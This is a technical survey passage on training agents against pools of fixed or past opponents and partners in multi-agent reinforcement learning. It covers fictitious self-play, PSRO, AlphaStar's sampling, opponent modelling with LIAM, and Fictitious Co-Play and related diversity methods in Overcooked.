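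When an agent trains against opponents drawn uniformly from its saved copies, it approximates a best response to the average of its history. This is the modern form of fictitious self-play, which Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver introduced in 2015. Qin and colleagues credit their 2015 version as the first successful use of fictitious play in large multi-step games with hidden information. That version also trained a separate model to imitate the agent's average behaviour. Zhang and colleagues note that recent work often replaces this model with random sampling, and they classify sumo training with δ = 0 as fictitious self-play and with δ = 1 as plain self-play.

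Fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games, where one player gains what the other loses. Lanctot and colleagues say it also converges in potential games, which include games where everyone shares the same reward. In both cases, the average of the players' past strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This matters for robustness because an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees its player at least a certain return against any opponent. The theorem does not strictly cover the sumo games, since both wrestlers lose 1,000 points in a draw.

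The theorem's guarantee does not cover a single best response to a frozen pool, because the theorem is about the average of a growing sequence of responses and the single response is only one term of that sequence. If the pool for a one-round game contains Rock and Paper, the best response is Paper, which earns half a point on average against the pool but loses every game to Scissors. In fictitious play, Scissors would eventually enter the record and later responses would take account of it, but a frozen pool gains no new members.

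Even a pool with exactly the equilibrium proportions gives the agent no incentive to learn the equilibrium mixture, the only policy that nobody can exploit. Against equal shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors, every policy earns zero on average, so always playing Rock scores as well as the mixture.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues generalized these ideas into a procedure called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is any method for computing a best response, and PSRO uses reinforcement learning as its oracle.

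1. Start with a small set of policies for each player. In the paper this is one policy that acts at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and record their average returns in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to compute a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability for each of that player's policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy against co-players drawn from the other players' meta-strategies, with one draw per episode.
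5. Add the new policies to the sets, play the missing matches, and go back to step 3.

PSRO leaves open how to compute the meta-strategy, and several older methods correspond to particular choices. If all the probability goes to the newest policy, each new policy is a response to the last one. If each of K policies gets probability 1/K, the procedure is fictitious play. If two players use the equilibrium of the payoff table, it is the double oracle algorithm. PSRO reduces to the uniform-pool objective when the pool is given, every policy has weight 1/K, and training stops after one response. The published algorithm starts with uniform meta-strategies, so its first pass through step 4 does this for whatever set of policies it receives.

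Zhang and colleagues work through the double oracle on rock-paper-scissors. With only Rock in the set, the best response is Paper. When the game is restricted to Rock and Paper, the equilibrium puts all the weight on Paper, so the next response is Scissors. With all three moves in the set, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third, and no new policy can gain anything against it. Uniform weights are slower here because the best response to equal shares of Rock and Paper is Paper, which is already in the set.

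Equilibrium weights have a weakness too, because they can leave some policies out of training. When the set is Rock and Paper, Rock gets no weight, so the new policy is not penalised for losing to it. Lanctot and colleagues warn that policies trained this way may not generalise to situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches, and can overfit to one equilibrium in games that have several. As a compromise, they give every policy a minimum probability. In Leduc, a small poker game, spreading 40% of the probability evenly across the policies brought play closest to equilibrium, while spreading 10% worked best against fixed opponents.

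A new response can also be useless even when the opponents are weighted by an equilibrium. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, construct a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the second player's equilibrium mixes Rock and Paper equally. The first player's best response is Paper, but its existing policies can already beat the second player's, and adding Paper still doesn't give it all the policies it needs for the equilibrium of the full game. They also argue that when the learner can't observe which of several opponents was drawn, the game becomes more random for it and therefore harder to learn. One of their remedies is to train against each new opponent separately and combine the results, using the blend of specialists from the previous section.

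#### Partners from other training runs

PSRO was motivated by the loss described in the first section, where laser-tag agents that had learned together scored much lower with partners from other runs. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the measurement with deep cognitive hierarchies, a parallel approximation of PSRO that trains a fixed number of levels at once. Each level responds to a mixture of policies from its own level and those below. The table gives the share of their score that agents lost with a partner from another run.

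| Laser-tag map | Learning side by side | Ten levels, mixture of policies | Ten levels, top policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Medium | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Large | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

The percentages fell mainly because agents did better with strangers. On the large map, pairs from different runs scored 15.90 points instead of 5.71, while pairs from the same run scored slightly less, 18.72 instead of 20.15. The method also helped with fewer levels, with losses of 24.6% at three levels and 15.6% at five. In the two games where agents trained side by side had hardly any trouble with strangers, the method lowered scores. In the game about reaching a destination, the score for pairs from the same run fell from 108.73 to 90.15.

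The last column is the most relevant to the uniform-pool objective because it covers one policy trained as a response to a mixture. On its own, this policy lost far less than a side-by-side learner on every map. However, its training mixture was not a uniform draw from a frozen pool, because a meta-strategy set the weights and the other levels were still learning. The strangers also came from runs of the same method.

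"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" also compared PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play, a deep-learning version of fictitious play, in Leduc poker. Neural fictitious self-play eventually came closer to equilibrium and was therefore harder to exploit. The other two methods earned more against fixed opponents, presumably because their policies had learned to recognise weaknesses and adapt to them during an episode. A best response is supposed to take advantage of the opponents it trained with, so we should expect it to be somewhat easier to exploit.

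### Drawing the difficult opponents more often

Uniform sampling from a long history wastes games on opponents that the agent already beats. The sumo experiment dealt with this by dropping old versions. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, instead chose opponents according to how well it was doing against them. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call this prioritised fictitious self-play. If x_k is the agent's current win rate against frozen opponent k, the probability of drawing that opponent is

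$$\Pr(k)=\frac{f(x_k)}{\sum_{j} f(x_j)}$$

Choosing f(x) = (1 − x)^p makes the agent play mostly against opponents that beat it, and a larger p concentrates the games further on the hardest ones. Choosing f(x) = x(1 − x) makes it play mostly against opponents of about its own strength. For a pool of three opponents, the probabilities are as follows.

| Sampling rule | Agent wins 90% | Agent wins 50% | Agent wins 10% |
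|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − x | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Vinyals and colleagues describe the first function as a smooth approximation of maximising the worst case, whereas uniform sampling maximises the average. The difference matters most for a rare but strong counter-strategy. Suppose an agent faces 900 frozen players, slightly more than AlphaStar's training produced, and loses every game to one of them but wins 90% of its games against the rest. Uniform sampling gives that one player about 0.1% of the games, so those losses barely affect the average. Weighting by (1 − x)² raises its share to about 10%.

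An agent learns little from opponents that are far too strong for it, so AlphaStar used the weighting x(1 − x) for struggling agents instead of concentrating their games on the hardest opponents. The main agents, which were the strongest in the system, normally played 50% of their games against prioritised past players and 35% in self-play. The remaining 15% were against past players they could no longer beat and "exploiters", agents trained to find the main agents' weaknesses.

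Vinyals and colleagues compared the sampling rules in a simplified experiment with one map, one of the game's three races and no exploiters. They measured strength with Elo ratings against a set of test agents, and forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
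| Uniform over past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised past versions | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent trained with prioritised sampling was rated 130 Elo points above the one trained with uniform sampling, which by the usual formula means it would win about 68% of games between them. Prioritised sampling made almost no difference to forgetting. Self-play gave a far higher rating than either pool but a much worse record against past versions, and the half-and-half mixture did best on both measures. In this game, uniform sampling from the past preserved old skills about as well as anything else, but the agent became strong slowly. Part of the gap in strength may be due to the fixed training budget, since a uniform draw includes many games against weak early versions.

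Adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating further, from 1,540 to 1,824. The full system also improved over time against held-out agents that followed particular human strategies, and on the public game server it rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. The paper acknowledges that those games did not directly measure whether an opponent who played the system repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

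The advantage of sampling from the past doesn't always appear. *Syllabus* (2024), a software library for choosing training tasks, compared self-play with uniform and prioritised sampling of past copies in the laser-tag game and found no difference in win rates against an opponent that acts at random. The test was weak, because training saved a copy of the agent only every 800 updates in a run of 4,000, which left few to sample, and beating a random opponent may not require past copies at all. *Syllabus* suggests that longer training may be necessary.

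### Populations that learn together

In population-based training in the strict sense, several agents learn at the same time and play with one another. Every so often, the weaker agents copy the network weights and settings of the stronger ones, with small random changes to the settings. Many papers use "population" more loosely, for any set of training partners. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of AlphaStar-style training, cites the success of population-based training in a team version of Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III, where the agents' objectives also changed during training.

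With the uniform-pool objective, only the ego agent learns. In population-based training, each agent's partners change as it learns, and the result is a group of agents from which researchers must choose one. Copying between agents can also make the group less diverse, and so less useful as a later training pool. Researchers can use the two methods in sequence by freezing a trained population and training a new agent against it. Fictitious Co-Play takes a similar approach in cooperative games.

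Bansal and colleagues noticed that agents trained for a very long time did well against their own opponents but poorly against others, such as those trained from a different random seed. They therefore trained three wrestlers at once, without copying, and drew each one's opponents at random from the current and past versions of all three. The best of the three then played the best of three wrestlers trained separately by self-play. Joint training was significantly better with the humanoid body but made little difference with the ant body. Bansal and colleagues suspect that separately trained ants behave too much alike for the extra variety to matter.

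AlphaStar's system also lies between the two methods. Twelve agents learned at once, but most of the main agents' opponents were frozen copies.

### Refinements and rivals in 2025 and 2026

Like AlphaStar's designers, *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends prioritised sampling because uniform sampling uses up games on past versions that are too weak or too strong to teach the agent much. PSRO now has many variants. Zhang and colleagues describe versions that train several responses in parallel, add policies that are harder to exploit, reward variety in the pool, or replace the Nash equilibrium with concepts that are easier to compute for more than two players.

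PSRO needs a lot of training, mainly because every player needs its own training run in every round. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) collect one set of games per round and use it to train all the players' responses. In Leduc poker, this reduces the number of training episodes over 100 rounds from 2 million to 1 million.

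The simplest version worked poorly there because games between existing policies rarely contain the situations that a new and better policy would create. The fix that worked best was to let players follow the response still in training half the time. This brought results close to those of ordinary PSRO, and adding a separate training run for each player every tenth round closed most of the remaining gap.

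The method provably still approaches an equilibrium, with an error of at most ε + 2Rη. Here ε is the error of each trained response, R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, and η is the share of exploratory play. At η = 0.5, the setting that worked best, the second term equals R, which is the most anyone could gain by changing strategy. The guarantee is therefore trivial at that setting, and only the experiments support using it.

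Other researchers question whether a pool of past versions is necessary. A policy that earns a bonus for acting unpredictably (an entropy bonus) is less likely to commit to Rock, and so less likely to start the cycle. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) cites 2025 work by Rudolph and colleagues, who found that ordinary policy-gradient learning with a well-tuned entropy bonus can match or beat specialised game-theoretic methods in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. A newer alternative, EMAgnet, restrains the policy by keeping the network close to a running average of its past weights, so the agent does not need to play against old copies.

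McDonald and colleagues compared these approaches in a simple fighting game whose attacks and defences counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. They trained five agents with each method for 25 million steps. The agents trained against prioritised past opponents had a positive average return against agents from every other method, including two versions of ordinary learning with an entropy bonus. But when they trained new opponents to beat each agent, they found no significant difference between prioritised sampling and ordinary learning. They tuned all the methods only lightly, so the ranking could change.

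Every method in that comparison also produced agents with the same weakness. As they improved, they became more reactive and less likely to attack first, and more of their games against an opponent that stood still ran out of time without a winner.

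## Ten fixed policies and an agent that must infer which one it faces

Most of the opponents in the previous section came out of the agent's own training, and nobody chose how they should differ. Researchers can also build a pool deliberately, so that its members differ in ways the ego agent has to notice. Papoudakis and colleagues built a pool of ten frozen policies for each of three games, one cooperative, one mixed and one competitive, to test how well an agent can work out what its co-player is doing when it sees only its own side of the game. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) had listed learning other agents' behaviour from incomplete observations as an open problem.

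### The games and their pools

In the cooperative game, double speaker-listener, two agents move among a red, a green and a blue landmark. Each agent has a colour and should go to the landmark of that colour, but it can see only the other agent's colour. The agents can send each other messages, which arrive one step later. At every step, both lose reward equal to their average distance from the correct landmarks.

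Each frozen co-player signals a colour by switching on one of five positions in its message, and different co-players use different positions for the same colour. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to assign three colours to different positions, and the pool contains at most ten of them. For movement, the researchers trained five pairs of agents to navigate by each other's messages, then combined each of the ten resulting movement policies with a signalling code.

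In level-based foraging, the mixed game, two agents collect four pieces of food on a grid. Each agent and each piece of food has a level, and agents next to a piece can pick it up if their levels sum to at least its level. An agent's reward is its contribution to the total collected, so it needs help with high-level food but earns more by taking low-level food alone. Four of the co-players follow hand-written rules, such as going to the nearest food or to the nearest food of a suitable level. The other six were trained with two multi-agent learning algorithms, three with each.

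The competitive game is a version of predator-prey in which the ego agent is the prey. It gains a point if a single predator catches it and loses a point if two or more do. Each of the ten "policies" is a team of three predators that the researchers drew at random from four hand-written and six trained ones. Two of the hand-written predators chase other predators, so some teams may be poor hunters.

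### What LIAM adds to a recurrent agent

The method, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), uses records of what each co-player saw and did in training. The researchers can collect these records because they control the pool, even though the ego agent can't see them.

At every step, a recurrent network called the encoder reads the ego agent's own observations and past actions and condenses them into a short list of numbers, the embedding z_t. A second network, the decoder, receives only the embedding and has to reconstruct the co-player's current observation and action. Write o_t and a_t for the ego agent's observation and action, and õ_t and c_t for the co-player's. Training then minimises

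$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big\lVert \hat{o}(z_t)-\tilde{o}_t\big\rVert^{2}-\log \hat{p}(c_t\mid z_t)\Big],\qquad z_t=f(o_1,\dots,o_t,\;a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

where f is the encoder, ô(z_t) is the decoder's guess at what the co-player sees, and p̂ gives its probabilities for the co-player's actions. The first term is the squared error of the guess. The second is zero if the decoder gave the co-player's actual action a probability of 1, and grows to 0.69 at a probability of one half and 2.3 at one tenth. The co-player's number k does not appear anywhere in the loss.

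The ego agent's policy acts on its current observation and z_t. Reinforcement learning trains this policy, and the encoder trains at the same time, but only on the loss above. LIAM does not use the decoder after training, so during play it has the same information as a plain recurrent agent.

The loss is closely related to the Bayesian belief described earlier. Squared error is lowest on average when the guess equals the mean of the true value given everything the agent has seen. If the true value is 1 for the right colour and 0 for the others, the mean for each colour is the probability of that colour. The second term is also lowest when the predicted action probabilities are correct given the agent's history. A perfect encoder and decoder would therefore produce correct beliefs about what the co-player sees and does. In foraging, for example, these beliefs cover not only the co-player's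 identity but also its location when it is out of sight.

### Returns against the ten policies

The researchers compared LIAM with agents that differ in what they learn from and what they can see during play.

| Agent | Extra training signal | What it reads during play |
|---|---|---|
| LIAM | Co-player's observations and actions | Its own observations and actions |
| Informed baseline | Co-player's observations and actions | The co-player's observations and actions too |
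| Plain recurrent agent | None | Its own observations and actions |
| VariBad | Its own next observations and rewards | Its own observations and actions |
| Policy classifier | Co-player's number, k | Its own observations and actions |

The informed baseline gives a rough upper limit on LIAM's returns, and the plain recurrent agent shows the returns without the extra loss. Averaged over five training runs, LIAM's returns were closer to the informed baseline's than to the plain agent's in all three games. VariBad, a method for adapting to unfamiliar tasks, did worse than LIAM. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute this to VariBad's training signal, which includes no data from the co-player's side.

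The plain agent's lower return is a failure of learning. The agent reads the same inputs as LIAM during play and maximises the same average return, so the best possible policy is the same for both. In principle, its recurrent network could have learned everything that LIAM's encoder learned. It apparently did not learn this from reward alone within the training budget, even with 40 million steps in the speaker-listener game.

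The policy classifier did nearly as well as LIAM in the speaker-listener game but clearly worse in foraging and predator-prey. In the speaker-listener game, the signalling codes differ sharply, and an agent that knows which code its co-player uses can work out its own colour from the next message. In the other two games, the classifier could not tell the policies apart. This is unsurprising because a forager that goes to the nearest food and one that goes to the nearest suitable food behave identically whenever the nearest food is suitable, and two predator teams can share members. Even if the classifier identified the predators' policy correctly, the prey would not know where an unseen predator is.

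Identifying the policy also worked less well in the speaker-listener game when the pool was larger. The researchers combined each of the ten signalling codes with each of the ten movement policies to make 100 co-players, then retrained both agents. The gap between LIAM and the classifier widened considerably. LIAM's embeddings for a single policy form several clusters, which the researchers think may correspond to different colours and messages. An embedding that encodes the colour and message can serve for many co-players who send the same message.

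In the speaker-listener game, returns fell substantially when the loss trained the decoder to reconstruct only the co-player's observations or only its actions. Returns also fell when the encoder could not read the ego agent's own actions, which include the messages it sends. The agent can't learn much from a reply without knowing which message it answers.

### A wrong belief and its correction

In the speaker-listener game, the co-player can see the ego agent's colour, so the decoder's reconstruction of the co-player's view includes a guess at that colour. After ten steps, both this guess and the prediction of the co-player's action were right more than 90% of the time. Action predictions were less accurate in the other two games, where the co-player is often out of view.

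Papoudakis and colleagues follow one episode in which the ego agent is red and its co-player is blue. At the start, the decoder gives each colour a value of about 0.3, close to the one third that a correct belief would assign before any evidence. By step 7, blue has the highest value, and the agent is heading for the blue landmark. It keeps sending different messages and watching how the co-player responds. After the tenth exchange, the guess changes and the agent turns towards the red landmark.

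The agent learns about its own colour from the co-player's movements. Presumably the movements show how the co-player reads messages, which narrows down which of the ten co-players it is and therefore what that co-player's messages mean. This works only if the co-player's behaviour affects what the agent observes. Otherwise, as the researchers acknowledge, LIAM learns only an average over the possible co-players.

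### Adapting within the pool and adapting to strangers

All these returns come from games against the training policies, so they do not show that the agent would cope with even an eleventh signalling code. The larger experiment doesn't show this either, because its agents trained on all 100 combinations. An agent trained on the original ten could easily have been tested with the other 90, though this would have been only a partial test, since only the pairings of codes and movement policies would have been new.

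*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later tested LIAM against unseen opponents. In Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker whose hands last two or three steps, LIAM and the paper's own method, MIX, did better than the other methods against both seen and unseen opponents. In longer games, MIX generally matched or beat every other method, including LIAM, and its advantage was largest when the opponents were most diverse. The paper suggests that LIAM suits very short games because it focuses on the opponent's current observation and next action.

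Jiang and colleagues argue that both predicting actions and telling policies apart generalise poorly, because neither teaches the agent how similar two co-players are. They instead train an encoder to place co-players at distances that match the differences in their behaviour, and estimate those differences from how often each pair of actions occurs in play. This gave higher returns against held-out opponents in all three of their games. In one game, where the aim is to keep a ball near the centre, an agent trained to predict actions did almost as well early on, but its return against held-out opponents fell as training continued.

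One shooter in the football pool was duplicated, so an encoder trained to separate the labels had to represent the two copies differently. The agent that relied on this encoder did poorly against the seven new shooters. A classifier that has to name near-duplicates would face the same difficulty.

### Does the agent need an explicit model?

Albrecht and Stone distinguish explicit models, which make predictions about another agent, from implicit ones, which store information about that agent within another component, such as the network that chooses actions. An explicit model can be inspected, as in the episode above, and used with different planning methods. An implicit model may fit more naturally with the decisions it informs. LIAM's advantage over the plain recurrent agent is evidence in favour of explicit models, but the plain agent may still have learned something about its co-players.

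Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues looked for such knowledge directly in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, put ingredients in a pot and serve soup. The ego agent was an ordinary recurrent network that learned only from reward. Each partner combined two frozen networks, one for preparing ingredients and one for serving. Partners differed in how many steps they had to wait between actions. The wait for each task was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, giving 36 possible partners. The ego agent could also tell its partner which task to do.

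With new partners in five small kitchens, this agent did better than both a network without memory and a recurrent agent that had trained with only one partner. It also more often assigned partners to the task they were faster at. The researchers then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than one trained on random numbers, but it improved as the agent watched its partner work.

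As a control, another recurrent agent met the same variety of partners but could not choose their tasks. Its memory held much less information about their speeds, less even than that of the agent trained with one partner. This fits the theory's prediction that an agent learns little it cannot use. Similarly, when the ego agent was faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work itself.

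In a second experiment, the partner could change in the middle of an episode. The agent had trained with such changes in half its episodes. Without them, it would have had no reason to learn to adapt to a new partner mid-episode. In testing, a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients was replaced after 300 steps by one who was fast at serving. Soup production recovered in all three kitchens tested, and the agent assigned the new partner tasks that suited its strengths.

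In a third experiment, the agent could sense only its own position, its orientation and what it was holding, and its partners acted at random to varying degrees. It still delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for the recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for the network without memory. However, the test partners acted at random either at most 10% or at least 90% of the time, so the agent only had to tell very good partners from very bad ones.

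These results show that reward alone can produce a useful model of a partner, but they don't show how often it will. For the first two experiments, the researchers trained five agents per kitchen and kept the best. The new partners also used the same two networks as the old ones and differed only in speed. The study didn't include an agent with an explicit partner model, so it doesn't show whether LIAM's extra loss would have helped.

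Recurrent agents can also do well without modelling anyone. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) rewarded four agents for predicting one another's actions. When the four learned together, they settled on predictable actions, so even agents that received no observations scored about 9, compared with 9.97 for recurrent agents that did. When fixed policies replaced two of the four, the recurrent agents' score fell to 4.80. The researchers then trained new agents alongside two fixed partners that repeated cycles of actions from a random starting point. The recurrent agents learned to identify the cycles, and agents without memory did worse. Frozen co-players that vary from episode to episode are therefore useful partly because they reward agents for using memory.

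The case for an explicit model of the partner is strongest when the partner is often out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added a separate memory to a recurrent agent in a cooperative cooking game where each cook sees only a 7-by-7 window. Much as in LIAM, they trained this memory on recorded data to predict the partner's location and actions. With 12 held-out partners, it raised the average reward from 163.3 to 183.1, a difference that could be chance given the reported errors. When the agent also trained with a better set of generated partners, adding the memory raised the reward from 181.6 to 249.0, a gain much harder to attribute to chance. Blocking the memory's output in the finished agent hurt performance most with the partners who were out of view most often. However, *JaxAHT* found that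 explicit modelling helped mainly in games where partners have to take different roles.

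## Cooking with strangers: Fictitious Co-Play and what belongs in the pool

The co-players in the previous section were all programs. To test how well agents play with people, researchers mostly use Overcooked, the cooking game from the partner-modelling experiments. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that became the standard test. Two cooks carry three onions to a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to a serving counter to earn the team 20 points.

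The five original kitchens pose different problems. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, where the cooks block each other unless both move in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, one cook can reach only the ingredients and dishes, and the other can reach only the pots and the serving counter. In Counter Circuit, each cook can carry onions around a long central counter, but passing them across it is faster.

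Human mistakes matter more in cooperative games than in competitive ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that expects a perfect opponent can only gain when a human plays badly, but in a cooperative game a mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues describe a human cook who is well placed to add the last onion to a pot but wants to fetch a dish instead. An agent that expects the human to add the onion also goes for a dish, and the pot stays unfilled.

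Agents trained by self-play, or in a small population that learned together, scored very well with copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues then paired them with a substitute for human players, a network trained to copy human actions from recorded games. The agents struggled to score even as well with this imitator as a second imitator did. Agents trained with an imitator scored much higher with it, and in most kitchens they also did better with real people, though by a smaller margin. These results suggested that an agent needed human data to cooperate with humans.

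### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results from a pool of artificial partners. In the first of the two stages of their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), they trained 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed, and froze three copies of each: the untrained network, the copy that earned closest to half the final reward, and the finished agent. Different seeds produce different conventions, such as which way to go round the ring, and the three copies add different levels of skill. The resulting 96 policies require only 32 training runs.

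In the second stage, a recurrent ego agent trained with partners drawn uniformly from this pool, so it maximised the uniform-pool objective. The name Fictitious Co-Play refers to fictitious self-play, which uses old copies to stop the agent from cycling in competitive games. Here, the old copies represent partners who are still learning.

The researchers compared FCP with self-play, with 32 agents that learned together, and with an agent trained with a human imitator. All used the same learning algorithm and network design. FCP delivered significantly more soups than the others with each of three groups of held-out partners. One group was untrained networks and another was self-play agents at the same three stages of training as FCP's own pool, so both favoured FCP. The third was an imitator built from held-out human games, and FCP beat even the agent that had trained with an imitator.

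In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, and earned ten cents per soup. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Averaged over the kitchens, teams with FCP delivered more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and they did not do worse in any kitchen. Participants also preferred FCP to every alternative, but only narrowly to the agent trained with human data (p = 0.047).

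The agents' movements suggest why. FCP moved in 35% of time steps, more than any other agent, which may mean it got stuck behind its partner less often. When there were two pots, it split its use of them about 55% to 45%, much as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

### Why weak partners help

To see which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues changed the pool and retrained the agent. In one version they removed the untrained and half-trained copies, in another they varied the width of the partners' networks and whether the networks had memory, and in a third they did both. The table gives the average number of soups per game with held-out partners.

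| Held-out partners | All three copies | Finished copies only | Finished copies, varied networks | All three copies, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitator | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

Without the weaker copies, the agent delivered less than half as many soups with the imitator and did significantly worse with people. Varying the networks recovered part of the loss but added nothing when the weaker copies were already in the pool.

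Adding seeds helped much less than including untrained and half-trained copies of each partner. With all three copies in the pool, 4 seeds gave 8.4 soups with the imitator, 32 gave 10.6 and 128 gave 10.8. A pool of 12 policies from 4 seeds was far better than a pool of 32 finished policies from 32 seeds. The experiment always removed the untrained and half-trained copies together, so it doesn't show which matters more.

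The sumo wrestlers learned little from opponents that fell over unaided, but a cooking agent can learn from a useless partner. The best response to a useless partner is to do all the work, while the best response to an expert is to do half and leave the rest to the expert. An agent trained only with experts never has to learn to do all the work itself. When paired with untrained partners, such an agent delivered one soup per game.

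People also stand still much more than fully trained self-play agents do, and an agent trained only with busy partners may wait when someone blocks its way. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". Untrained partners presumably block the agent often during training. Including them should help least in Forced Coordination, where no player can deliver soup alone, so games with an untrained partner contribute little to the average.

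*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also trained agents with a variety of suboptimal partners and reports that the agents coordinated well with 40 people. But partners that differ in skill may not differ in the roles they play. *PopGen* (2026) used scripted partners that each did only part of the job. When the partner filled the pot but did not start the cooking, an FCP agent fetched dishes but never started the pot, and served nothing. When the partners did the serving, FCP agents did little, while *PopGen*'s own agent switched to loading onions.

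### Making partners differ on purpose

Strouse and colleagues expected that more complex games might need unrealistically large pools, and suggested rewarding the partners for being different from one another. Several methods do this in the first stage. In the second stage, they still train one agent on an average over the pool, although the original version of one of them, MEP, draws difficult partners more often.

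#### Differences in behaviour

Trajectory diversity (TrajeDi) and the maximum entropy population (MEP) both reward partners for behaving differently. Let π̄ be the average of the N partners' action probabilities in some state, and let H be entropy, which is zero for a certain action and largest when all actions are equally likely. MEP adds the first quantity below to the partners' reward. TrajeDi adds a version of the second, computed over whole courses of play instead of single states:

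$$H(\bar\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\bar\pi)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(\pi_i)$$

Suppose one partner always goes left and another always goes right. Both quantities are then ln 2, or about 0.69. If both partners instead choose by tossing a coin, the first is still 0.69 but the second is zero. Partners can therefore earn MEP's bonus by all being equally unpredictable.

They can also end up nearly identical. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied the second measure to every pair in pools of eight. In Forced Coordination, the closest pair of MEP partners differed by 0.005, compared with 0.112 for the closest pair in an FCP pool.

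TrajeDi's weakness is that it rewards differences that don't matter to the other cook, such as different routes to the same pot. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work showed such methods can yield only minor variations on one strategy.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) has the best comparison of MEP and TrajeDi with FCP. Each method had a pool of 36 co-players and the same amount of training. Paired with a human imitator in Counter Circuit, agents trained on MEP's pool scored 109, those trained on FCP's scored 96, and those trained on TrajeDi's scored 60. In Coordination Ring, MEP and FCP were level.

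#### Differences in taste

The partners in all of these pools try to score well at the game. Yu and colleagues built a kitchen where agents can cook onion or tomato soup, but fetching tomatoes takes much more walking. They found that every policy in the FCP pool cooked onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the FCP agent added onions and ruined it.

Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), gives each pool partner its own reward,

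$$R_w=w_1\phi_1+w_2\phi_2+\dots+w_m\phi_m$$

where each φ records an event, such as picking up a tomato, and the weights w are random. A partner might, for example, enjoy handling tomatoes and dislike dishes. It trains alongside an agent that maximises the ordinary game reward. Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward can account for any fixed policy that depends only on the current state. In practice, though, the pool can contain only tastes that fit the researchers' list of events.

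Random weights also produce many near-duplicates, so the researchers filled half the pool with the biased policies whose event counts differed most and the other half with MEP partners. Keeping all the biased policies enlarged the pool from 36 to 54 policies but lowered scores in two of the three kitchens they tested. It also reduced the share of MEP partners from half to a third, so the duplicates may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

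With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the HSP agent scored 278 and the other three methods scored between 16 and 23. The researchers also recruited 60 people, divided among five kitchens. In the kitchen with the distant tomatoes, only the HSP agent correctly added a tomato to a pot that already held some. When people there preferred onions, it scored 340, against 325 to 344 for the other agents, so learning about tomatoes did little to lower its score.

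#### Differences in who works with whom

The remaining methods look at scores instead of actions, and try to build partners that are incompatible with one another. This comes closer to what the ego agent needs, because partners that require different responses will usually do badly together. If J(i, j) is the return when partners i and j play together, LIPO trains partner i to maximise, roughly,

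$$J(i,i)-\lambda\,J(i,j)$$

where j is another partner in the pool and λ sets how much incompatibility counts. BRDiv, from Rahman and colleagues, gives each partner a separate best response. It rewards high returns between a partner and its own best response, and low returns between that partner and the best responses to others.

Both objectives also reward sabotage. A partner could begin every game by stepping left twice, then make soup if the other cook does the same and block the pot otherwise. Its self-play return is high and its return with strangers is zero, so it scores as well as possible without cooking in a new way. Chaudhary and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. An agent trained with this partner learns a handshake that no person will ever require. If the pool contains several partners with different handshakes, the agent cannot satisfy them all.

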